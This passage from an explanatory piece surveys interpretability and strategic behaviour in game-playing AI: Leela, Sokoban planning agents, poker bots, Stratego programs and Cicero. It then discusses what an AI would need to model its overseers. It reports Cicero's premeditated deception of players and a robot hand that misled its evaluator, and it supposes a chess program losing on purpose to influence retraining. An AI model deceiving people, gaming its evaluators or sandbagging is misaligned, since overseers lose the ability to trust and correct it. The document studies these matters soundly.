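Here h is the list of activations for a square after a given layer, m is the average size of such lists in that layer, and v is a direction of length 1, computed from the ordinary positions, that strengthens the network's preference for a concept. A negative α weakens that preference. The best setting used α = −0.5 at layer 13, just before the last layer, to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats.

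They chose this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. With it, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. They then applied the same setting to the separate forgotten set, after removing the 53 puzzles that appeared in both, and the network solved 71.7% of the rest. Random directions of the same length helped much less.

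This is causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failure, but it does not establish that the preference overrides a solution found in an earlier layer. In the general set, the same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it also helped where there was no earlier solution to restore. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, and in 98.3% of the forgotten ones the first move was a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards such moves would raise the score. The researchers tested for this and found that a concept's association with these kinds of move explains part of its effect. Three of the four safety terms still worked better than that association predicted. In ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose, the same push might make the network weaker.

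### What an internal algorithm does not settle

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* concludes that a network can contain a working algorithm that affects the output without determining it. Someone who had found look-ahead in Leela's network and confirmed it by patching would have predicted that the network plays a mate in two when its own layers have ranked that mate first, but in the forgotten puzzles it does not. A wrong move also does not show that the network lacks the calculation that would have found the right one.

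This limits what alignment researchers can guarantee by finding a procedure inside a network. Even if the procedure reliably computed the intended answer, they would still have to show that nothing later in the network outweighs it in the situations that matter. The chess researchers found the forgotten puzzles only because they could compare each layer's moves with verified answers. Their evidence is narrow, since they found the forgetting in several Leela networks but tested its cause in only one, and they do not know exactly how the preference for safe moves works inside it.

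In play, Leela's search also affects the outcome. When the researchers restored the search and let it examine 8 positions per move, Leela found the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. That share rose to 92.0% with 128 positions and 99.1% with 2,048.

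## Plans inside agents trained on box-pushing puzzles

The look-ahead in Leela's chess network fades at about the seventh move. A much smaller network, with 1.29 million parameters, plays the puzzle Sokoban and forms plans that predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right through a warehouse seen from above, pushes a box by walking into it, and has to get every box onto a marked target square.

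The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can't be moved, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. If that corner isn't a target, the level is lost, even though the player can keep moving. A box can also block the only corridor to another box. The standard levels have 64 playable squares, four boxes and four targets. Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

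### An agent with no built-in search

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained on Sokoban without the game rules or search procedure that AlphaZero has. This "model-free" agent receives a picture of the board, chooses a step and gets a reward. It gains 10 points for solving the level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step.

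The network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, so every square has its own list of activations. A layer updates each square's list from the lists in the three-by-three patch around it. The network runs through all its layers three times before each step (each run is a "tick"), and the memory carries over to the next step.

After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on, compared with 96% for the next best network. Guez and colleagues compared it only with other programs, so there is no basis for calling it superhuman. They judged planning by three signs in the agent's behaviour: success on new layouts, learning from little data, and better results with more computation. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers held it still for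 a few steps at the start of a level, so that the network ran longer on the same picture, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Extra computation can help only if the network still has something to work out, but that need not be a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore looked inside an agent of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually require an explicit model of the environment, which a model-free agent lacks. Under their definition, which drops that requirement, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

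### Reading the plan

To find out whether the agent forms plans, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and the researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations that one layer's memory holds for that square. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the raw board.

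The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave it would usually be right. The researchers therefore computed a score for each answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and averaged the five scores. A probe that always answered "never" would score close to 1 on that answer and 0 on the four directions, for an average of about 0.2. The averages for the network's second layer were:

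| Question | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, 3×3 patch | Raw board, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the agent arrive from? | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Which way will a box go? | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Giving the probe a wider view doubled its score on the raw board but added little on the network, so the network stores its forecast for a square mostly at that square. A linear probe can't work out a route from nearby squares, so the gap between the columns measures computation the network has already done.

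### Forming and revising the plan

When the researchers drew the box probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. They redrew the arrows after each tick and saw some routes extend forward from a box and others backward from a target. Several routes could grow at once.

Some routes changed before the agent moved. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and within a few ticks the arrows showed a longer route that avoided this. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan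 changed in some cases but not others.

These are selected examples, many from handmade levels, but one experiment tested the same idea quantitatively. It used levels where a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing the box onto that target blocks the way to a second box at the far end. If a plan grows backward from the far end, longer corridors should need more time. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without any enforced waiting. It needed two steps of waiting to solve at least half at length 10, and three at length 14.

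### Writing a plan into the network

Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plan by steering, as in the chess network. To make a square represent a particular probe answer, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the square's activations. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

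| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers wrote only one arrow on the long route, and the network filled in the rest. Without the "never" marks, success fell, most sharply for the agent's own path, so some of the effect comes from closing the short route. Writing in one correct direction also let the agent solve some of the 200 levels that it always failed without extra time.

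The plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and trained new probes on each copy. Copies whose activations predicted future moves better also gained more from waiting five steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

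### Pacing to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. The agent lost 0.1 points with each step, so this looked wasteful. They found 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which started within the first five steps.

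The cycles came when the agent's plan was poor. At the start of a cycle, the box probe's F1 score was 51%, against 68% at the same point in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 otherwise. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. The researchers also retrained the agent with an option to stand still at a lower penalty than walking. As they lowered that penalty, the agent more often stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on both stayed about the same. Most of the pacing therefore seems to be a way of getting more time to compute, although some cycles may be accidents.

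Waiting six steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, without it the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested interventions on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. For a probe with weights p, they made the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's score, h·p, to a chosen value α:

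h′ = h + (p / p·p) · max(0, α − h·p)

If the score is 4 and α is 30, the change adds 26 to the score. The researchers then checked whether the agent's next move followed the new plan. Changing a box's planned direction worked in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. For the agent's own direction, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

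### The channels and kernels that carry a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 activations, called channels, for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels, which are active on the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term path channel stores the second move until the first box has passed.

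Erasing the information the path channels had stored from previous ticks lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Writing directly to the agent-movement channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The gain for box movement was small, from 82.5% to 86.3%. The researchers attribute these gains to the probes having also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

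Kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another, extend the paths. In an invented example, a row of seven squares has a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The picture of the board activates the "push right" channel at square 1 and at square 6, from which a push would reach the target. One kernel passes activation a square to the right and another passes it a square to the left. After one round, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active. After two rounds, squares 1 through 6 are active and the route is complete. Extending the path from the box alone would take five rounds. Other kernels, with smaller weights, let a path turn a corner when it can't continue straight.

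Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase it step by step, allowing another route to form. If two routes remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until only the stronger one stays active. Setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active.

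This changes the team's 2024 conclusion, made with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They had defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, and had found no sign of simultaneous plans or of a mechanism for choosing between them. The later paper describes both, although the choice does not depend on an estimate of each route's reward. The researchers studied one network in detail and found the same kinds of kernel in four others trained separately.

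### Planning, or a trick for grids?

Bush and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the agent's behaviour might come from complicated heuristics instead of planning. They reply that the plans are visible inside the network, that changing them changes what the agent does, and that they form in situations absent from training. The network still formed routes on boards with extra boxes, with walls that appeared and disappeared, and even with the agent itself removed.

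Results on larger boards were mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's last part, which accepts only one board size, with probes for the next move. The agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both directions. It solved long zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger ones, however long it waited. In the later paper, multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level, which suggests that the network's representation of long paths had been fading out.

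The method is specific to grids. It relies on a memory shaped like the board and on moves that affect only neighbouring squares, and Sokoban offers obvious places to start planning from both ends. It still meets Bush's definition of planning, which does not require a method to work on other kinds of problems. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network on Sokoban, and preliminary results in a simplified Pac-Man, also a grid game. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

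### What a readable plan is worth

An overseer who reads the path channels can see when the agent is about to block a corridor and redirect it before it pushes the box. In a network this small, researchers can also check their reading of the plan by letting the agent finish the level. Finding a plan in a large general agent would be harder, because nobody could list its possible actions in advance or expect its memory to be laid out like a map of the problem.

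Reading a plan also doesn't show what training has taught the agent to prefer. The reward penalises every step, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but its path channels do not record length. The agent tends to choose the shorter route because that route connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. Preferring whichever route connects first is a small, harmless proxy for preferring the shorter route, much as the corner was a proxy for the cheese in the maze mouse's case. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for the mechanism is strong, but the claim that the path activations amount to goals or values rests on an analogy.

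Changing the agent's plan also did not change how it made plans. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped intervening to favour a poor route, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

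## What a game engine can want, and whom it can model

If a Sokoban agent returns to a good route after an interruption, it is natural to say that it wants to solve the level. People disagree about whether such language fits a game program and how much we can conclude from it. Their usual example is a chess engine.

### Does a chess engine try to win?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. In *The Problem*, it uses the chess engine Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it has desires or emotions. MIRI argues that Stockfish qualifies because it won't go easy whatever its opponent does, changes its plans when something blocks them, and prepares for obstacles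 many moves ahead. MIRI expects any AI system that can complete long, difficult tasks to be equally persistent, and therefore to treat people who interfere as obstacles.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay on an online forum, disputes this. It points out that after training, an engine gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing. If its opponent makes an illegal move, the engine neither claims the game nor cheats in return. It does not bait weak players, try to annoy human ones, or look for extra games to win. The essay argues that no amount of training would produce such behaviour, because the training environment never rewarded it.

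Some of these observations show more than others. The lack of reward after training shows little, since training has already shaped how the engine plays, and the same is true of any system whose training stops before release. Whether a program baits its opponent depends on whose replies it predicts, not on whether it has a goal. AlphaZero's search assumes an opponent that plays like itself, so it assigns little value to traps for weak players, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo set traps because it predicted KataGo's replies. The observations about illegal moves and extra games show more, because both lie outside the engine's domain. AlphaZero has no input that could indicate cheating and no output for requesting a rematch.

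The author accepts that, among legal chess moves, an engine does optimise winning or some proxy for it. The dispute is about what this implies elsewhere. Suppose U and V are two ways of scoring outcomes, and

U(x) = V(x) for every legal chess position x

Goal U might value only wins on the board, while goal V also values secretly swapping the opponent's pieces. Training on legal positions gives the same feedback for both, so it cannot favour V, and any part of the network that modelled the world outside the board would be wasted. The CoinRun agent's two possible goals were also indistinguishable in training, but researchers could move the coin and see which one the agent followed. They can't run such a test on an engine because its network receives only positions.

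### Safe because its moves can be listed

The essay's author said many people believe that enough optimisation would make even a chess bot dangerous. A MIRI employee who helped write *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone express that belief. Something like it does appear in older work. According to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post, Stephen Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives" argued that a computer whose goal was to win at chess would threaten anything in its way, including people.

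The MIRI employee's own position is that chess engines do pursue goals but are safe because they have very few possible outputs. Developers can generate every output in advance and check whether any could cause a catastrophe. AlphaGo Zero has 362 possible actions, so a person could read the whole list in an hour or two. A system that writes 20-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible messages, which is too many for anyone to check.

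The argument needs both a short list of outputs and a known, limited effect for any sequence of them. A program that can output only 0 or 1 could write any message if another program read its outputs as text, and a program that can only open or shut a valve could cause an explosion. AlphaGo Zero's actions are easy to check because Go is a closed game.

The essay's author later rejected the number of outputs as the criterion and proposed the narrowness of training instead. A language model can output any text, but the author predicted that training one to play chess would make it good at chess without giving it a desire to win. Neither side offered an experiment. The two sides came closer to agreeing about theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs. The MIRI employee guessed that most of these would be safe even under heavy optimisation but could imagine designs that generalise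 dangerously.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". The author says a system has a goal if a simple description predicts its behaviour wherever it could act. "Trying to win" predicts an engine's moves but not its failure to do anything else that would help it win. For the MIRI employee, a goal is an end that a system pursues within its domain, more or less robustly. The behavioural test in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023) makes the difference easier to see. A system "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Stockfish overcomes almost any obstacle its opponent can create on the board, but it does nothing to stop someone from closing the program.

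Researchers still disagree about whether a general system that can complete long tasks must have goals that survive a wide range of obstacles. Chess engines provide some evidence that it need not, since they plan far ahead toward a goal confined to the board. But this evidence applies only to tasks that people can isolate in the same way. In a large engineering project, delays and other people's objections are part of the problem the system has to solve.

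### Why poker programs bluff

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a program can choose good moves without estimating what its opponent knows. Poker players hide their cards, and a good player sometimes bluffs by betting heavily with a weak hand. The right amount of bluffing follows from the sizes of the bets and doesn't require insight into the opponent's mind.

Suppose a pot holds 100 chips. Anna's hand is equally likely to be strong, in which case she beats Ben, or weak, in which case she loses to him. She can bet 100 or check (bet nothing), and Ben can call her bet or fold. If a fraction q of her bets are bluffs, calling earns Ben on average

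200q − 100(1 − q)

This is zero when q is 1/3. Anna therefore bets with every strong hand and half her weak ones, so one bet in three is a bluff and Ben does equally well by calling or folding. If Ben calls half the time, a bluff wins 100 as often as it loses 100, so Anna gains nothing by bluffing more or less. With these strategies Anna earns 75 chips a hand on average. She would earn 50 if she never bluffed, because Ben would learn to fold, or if she always bet, because he would learn to call.

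This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. The calculation above did not use Ben's temperament or past play. His belief that a bet is a bluff with probability 1/3 follows from Anna's strategy and the rules.

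Programs find such strategies in much larger games by reducing regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds:

R = max over a of Σₜ [vₜ(a) − πₜ · vₜ]

Here vₜ(a) is the value of action a in round t, and πₜ · vₜ is the average value of the strategy the player used. If Ben folds to ten bets, five of them bluffs, calling every time would have earned him 5 × 200 − 5 × 100 = 500 more chips. His regret is 500, so the program makes him call more often, which makes bluffing less attractive to Anna. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains that if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero in a two-player game of this kind, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization applies the same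 idea separately at every point where a player has to decide, treating all situations the player can't tell apart as one.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used a version of this method for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it beat champion players in 2017 with "overbets", very large bets that top players did not use at the time. Between sessions it used its opponents' bet sizes to decide which parts of its own strategy to compute in more detail, not to guess how a particular professional thought.

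Its successor, Pluribus, learned by self-play to play against five opponents at once. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. Two more professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Pluribus won about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the games against five professionals and 32 in the games against one, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that begin a hand. At the higher rate, Pluribus would win about 480 big blinds over 10,000 hands. But one top professional finished roughly even, according to *SpinGPT* (2025).

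Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. Adapting is risky because a player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit an opponent can be exploited in return, and the opponent may change tactics at any moment. Known methods of adapting also needed too many hands to compete with people outside small games. Brown told Popular Science, in *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, that the program bluffs to stay unpredictable, since opponents would fold if it bet only with good hands.

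Pluribus's bluffs have weaker theoretical support than Anna's. In a six-player game, its method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and playing one would not guarantee a good result. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, notes that Brown and Sandholm aimed instead for a program that consistently beat people in practice. Bluffing also does not require a method designed to find an equilibrium. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), an agent that learned the value of each action from its rewards bluffed in a very small poker game. It bluffed less often than a regret-based program, but its bluffs succeeded more often, and the two performed about equally well.

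### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program called DeepNash by self-play. It uses no search and has no explicit model of what the opponent's pieces are likely to be. Its input consists of its own pieces, the public information about both sides' pieces and the last 40 moves.

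Simple self-play often goes round in circles in games like this. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who shows heads too often teaches the opponent to exploit it, switches to tails, and starts the chase again. DeepNash's training avoids this by subtracting a penalty from each player's reward,

η · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

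where π(a) is the probability the player gives to its chosen action, π_ref(a) is the probability a reference strategy gives it, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent receives the same amount as a bonus. The penalty damps the swings until both players settle. Training then makes the settled strategy the new reference and repeats the process. In simple games, this provably leads to an equilibrium. In Stratego, the researchers could not measure how close DeepNash came, because finding the best possible opponent would take far too much computation.

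DeepNash's games contain clear bluffs. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the scout were a 10. The opponent brought up the spy, the only piece that can beat a 10 by attacking, and lost the spy to the scout. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way.

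DeepNash was a strong player but not a superhuman one. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and placed third in its rankings. But *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most players had left the site by then and that the final list for 2022 has only 25 names. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, with losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

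Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with the $3 million to $4.5 million they estimate for DeepNash. The researchers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly over three weeks.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos explicitly estimates the hidden pieces. A "belief network", trained on the program's games against itself, predicts the opponent's pieces. The search samples possible arrangements from these predictions, plays out each candidate move with Ataraxos's own network moving for both sides, and then adjusts its choice. In effect, Ataraxos treats every opponent as a copy of itself, which can fail against other players. The search normally includes a penalty that keeps its choices close to the network's.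 Without the penalty, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the network's 2,095 without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had fitted to quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

People who played Ataraxos found it "preternaturally lucky", and its opponents seemed to do what it wanted. A person with that ability would probably be a good judge of character, but Ataraxos chose its moves the same way against everyone.

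### Cicero, which spoke to its opponents

Other players are harder to ignore in Diplomacy. Seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep a promise. Meta's program Cicero, published in 2022, combined a module that planned moves with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. The planning module predicted what each of the other players would do from the board and from their conversations, so Cicero, unlike Pluribus, changed its predictions about a player based on what that player had said.

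Meta reported that Cicero played 40 games in an online league against players who did not know it was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. That ranking does not show that Cicero was stronger than the best players, though *AI Deception* (2023) says that it beats human experts.

Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest. Its messages were supposed to reflect the moves it was planning when it sent them, although it could change its plan later. *AI Deception* disputes this and accuses Cicero of "premeditated deception". In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea and then told England that it would help defend it. A later change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero made the agreement with Germany before its promise to England. In another case, Cicero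 broke an agreement with Russia by attacking it. That is weaker evidence, since Cicero may have planned to keep the agreement and changed its plan later. Cicero also explained an absence by saying that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, but it probably reflects the human messages Cicero learned from more than its plans.

Human judgements do not settle the matter. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), people who played with Cicero marked 14.4% of its 6,960 messages to them as lies. But they were poor at detecting lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages from other people. They were also less honest with Cicero, admitting that 3.7% of all the messages they sent were deliberate lies to it and 0.6% were lies to other people. Some Diplomacy programs, as in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, negotiated through binding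 contracts and so could not break an agreement.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* separates deception learned by trial and error from deception that targets another agent's reasoning, and gives Cicero as an example of the first kind. That classification is right only in the sense that Cicero had no separate model of what other players would infer from its messages. It did model the players by predicting what they would do.

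### What modelling an overseer would take

The people who played Pluribus and Cicero were also testing them, but neither program had any information about that role. To model its overseers as overseers, a system would need four things:

- information about the overseers, in its inputs or its training data;
- actions that can affect what the overseers believe or do;
- a training signal that rewards using those actions to influence them, directly or indirectly;
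- knowledge of whether it is being trained or tested.

The table applies these conditions to the game programs and, for comparison, to the simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a camera so that its evaluator thought it had grasped an object.

| System | Whose behaviour it predicts | Information about overseers | Actions that affect overseers | Reward for influencing them | Knowledge of training or testing |
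|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, KataGo | An opponent like itself | None | Only through game results | No | None |
| Libratus, Pluribus | Players using computed strategies | None | Only through game results | No | None |
| DeepNash | No explicit prediction | None | Only through game results | No | None |
| Ataraxos | A copy of itself | None | Only through game results | No | None |
| Cicero | Each human player | General text about people | Messages and game results | No direct reward | None known |
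| Robot hand | No one, as far as is known | None known | Blocking the camera's view | Yes, through human approval | None known |

A chess program could in principle influence its developers by losing on purpose, since they may retrain or replace it when it loses. But nothing in its input connects a loss with retraining, and its training penalises every loss. A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* adds that the program's size may matter too. The research group Epoch AI estimated that AlphaGo had about 8.2 million parameters, which may be too few to hold a detailed model of the world beyond the board.

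As far as is known, the robot hand met only the second and third conditions, and that was enough to mislead its evaluator. Cicero met a different combination of conditions. It had information about people and could talk to them, but its training rewarded good play and human-like messages.

Cicero is also the hardest program to judge on the third condition. Training a program to predict what people write rewards it for modeling people in general, including overseers. A language model trained on enough text about AI could learn about developers and tests in the same way, even if no one designed a reward for doing so.

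## Whether weaker humans can learn from and supervise a stronger system

None of these game programs can model the people who oversee it, but people can still use them to practise overseeing a stronger system. An overseer has to judge answers they could not have produced, and in most fields nobody can say afterwards which judgements were right. In chess and Go, an engine can check them. A person plays the weaker party, a master or a program gives advice, and a still stronger engine marks each decision. The marking is imperfect, since engines misjudge fortresses in chess and large rings of stones in Go, but in ordinary positions it is far more reliable than a human's.

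The evidence that people can learn from a stronger system is more encouraging than the evidence that they can supervise one. Learning makes a person a better player, but a supervisor has to steer or check the system while remaining weaker than it.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

The probes described earlier can test a network only for concepts that people have already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero's network had learned and people had not. They posted an earlier version in October 2023.

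They began with AlphaZero's search. From a given position, they took the line of play the search preferred and a line it had rated lower, ignoring pairs with similar ratings. They ran the positions along both lines through the network and stored one layer's activations, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the rejected one. A concept is then a list of weights v, one for each activation, that solves

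minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every move t up to T

In words, the concept must score at least as high along the preferred line as along the rejected one and use as few activations as possible. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. A list of zeros satisfies every constraint as written, so a working version must exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

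Suppose a layer has three activations and the required gap is 1. After one move, the activations in the preferred line exceed those in the rejected line by (2, 1, 0), and after two moves by (2, −1, 1). The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 both times. It uses only the first activation. The second gets no weight, and its difference changes sign between the two moves. The researchers added more constraints from rejected lines that split off later, to make v less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison.

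They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable. For each one, they collected "prototypes", positions in which AlphaZero's preferred plan satisfied the concept's constraints. The student was an early version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

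Students taught with prototypes improved faster than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being more instructive in general, regardless of the concept they share.

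The other test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They approximated v as a weighted sum of k of these directions, u₁ to uₖ, and computed

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

Each term is the error left after the best possible approximation. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. It measures whether a concept shows up in grandmasters' games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom use could pass as new.

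### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

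| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 points |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The net gain of 11 puzzles averages 0.85 per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for these results. The gain would probably still be larger than expected by chance, but by a narrower margin.

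The lack of a comparison group is a larger problem than the arithmetic. The grandmasters might have improved simply because AlphaZero's solutions taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for non-obvious ideas. Testing each grandmaster on concepts that only the others had studied would have helped show whether they had learned the concepts or just to expect strange moves. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

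In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six by the textbook values, but stands better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

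Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the positions that belong to this concept have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned a skill that neither he nor the researchers could put into words. Such a skill is useful to a player, but an overseer would also need to notice AlphaZero's mistakes. The grandmasters were learning to agree with AlphaZero, and they got no credit for noticing when it was wrong.

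### Go players since AlphaGo

Four people and 13 concepts are a small sample, but a whole profession has been learning from superhuman Go programs since 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to score each move as

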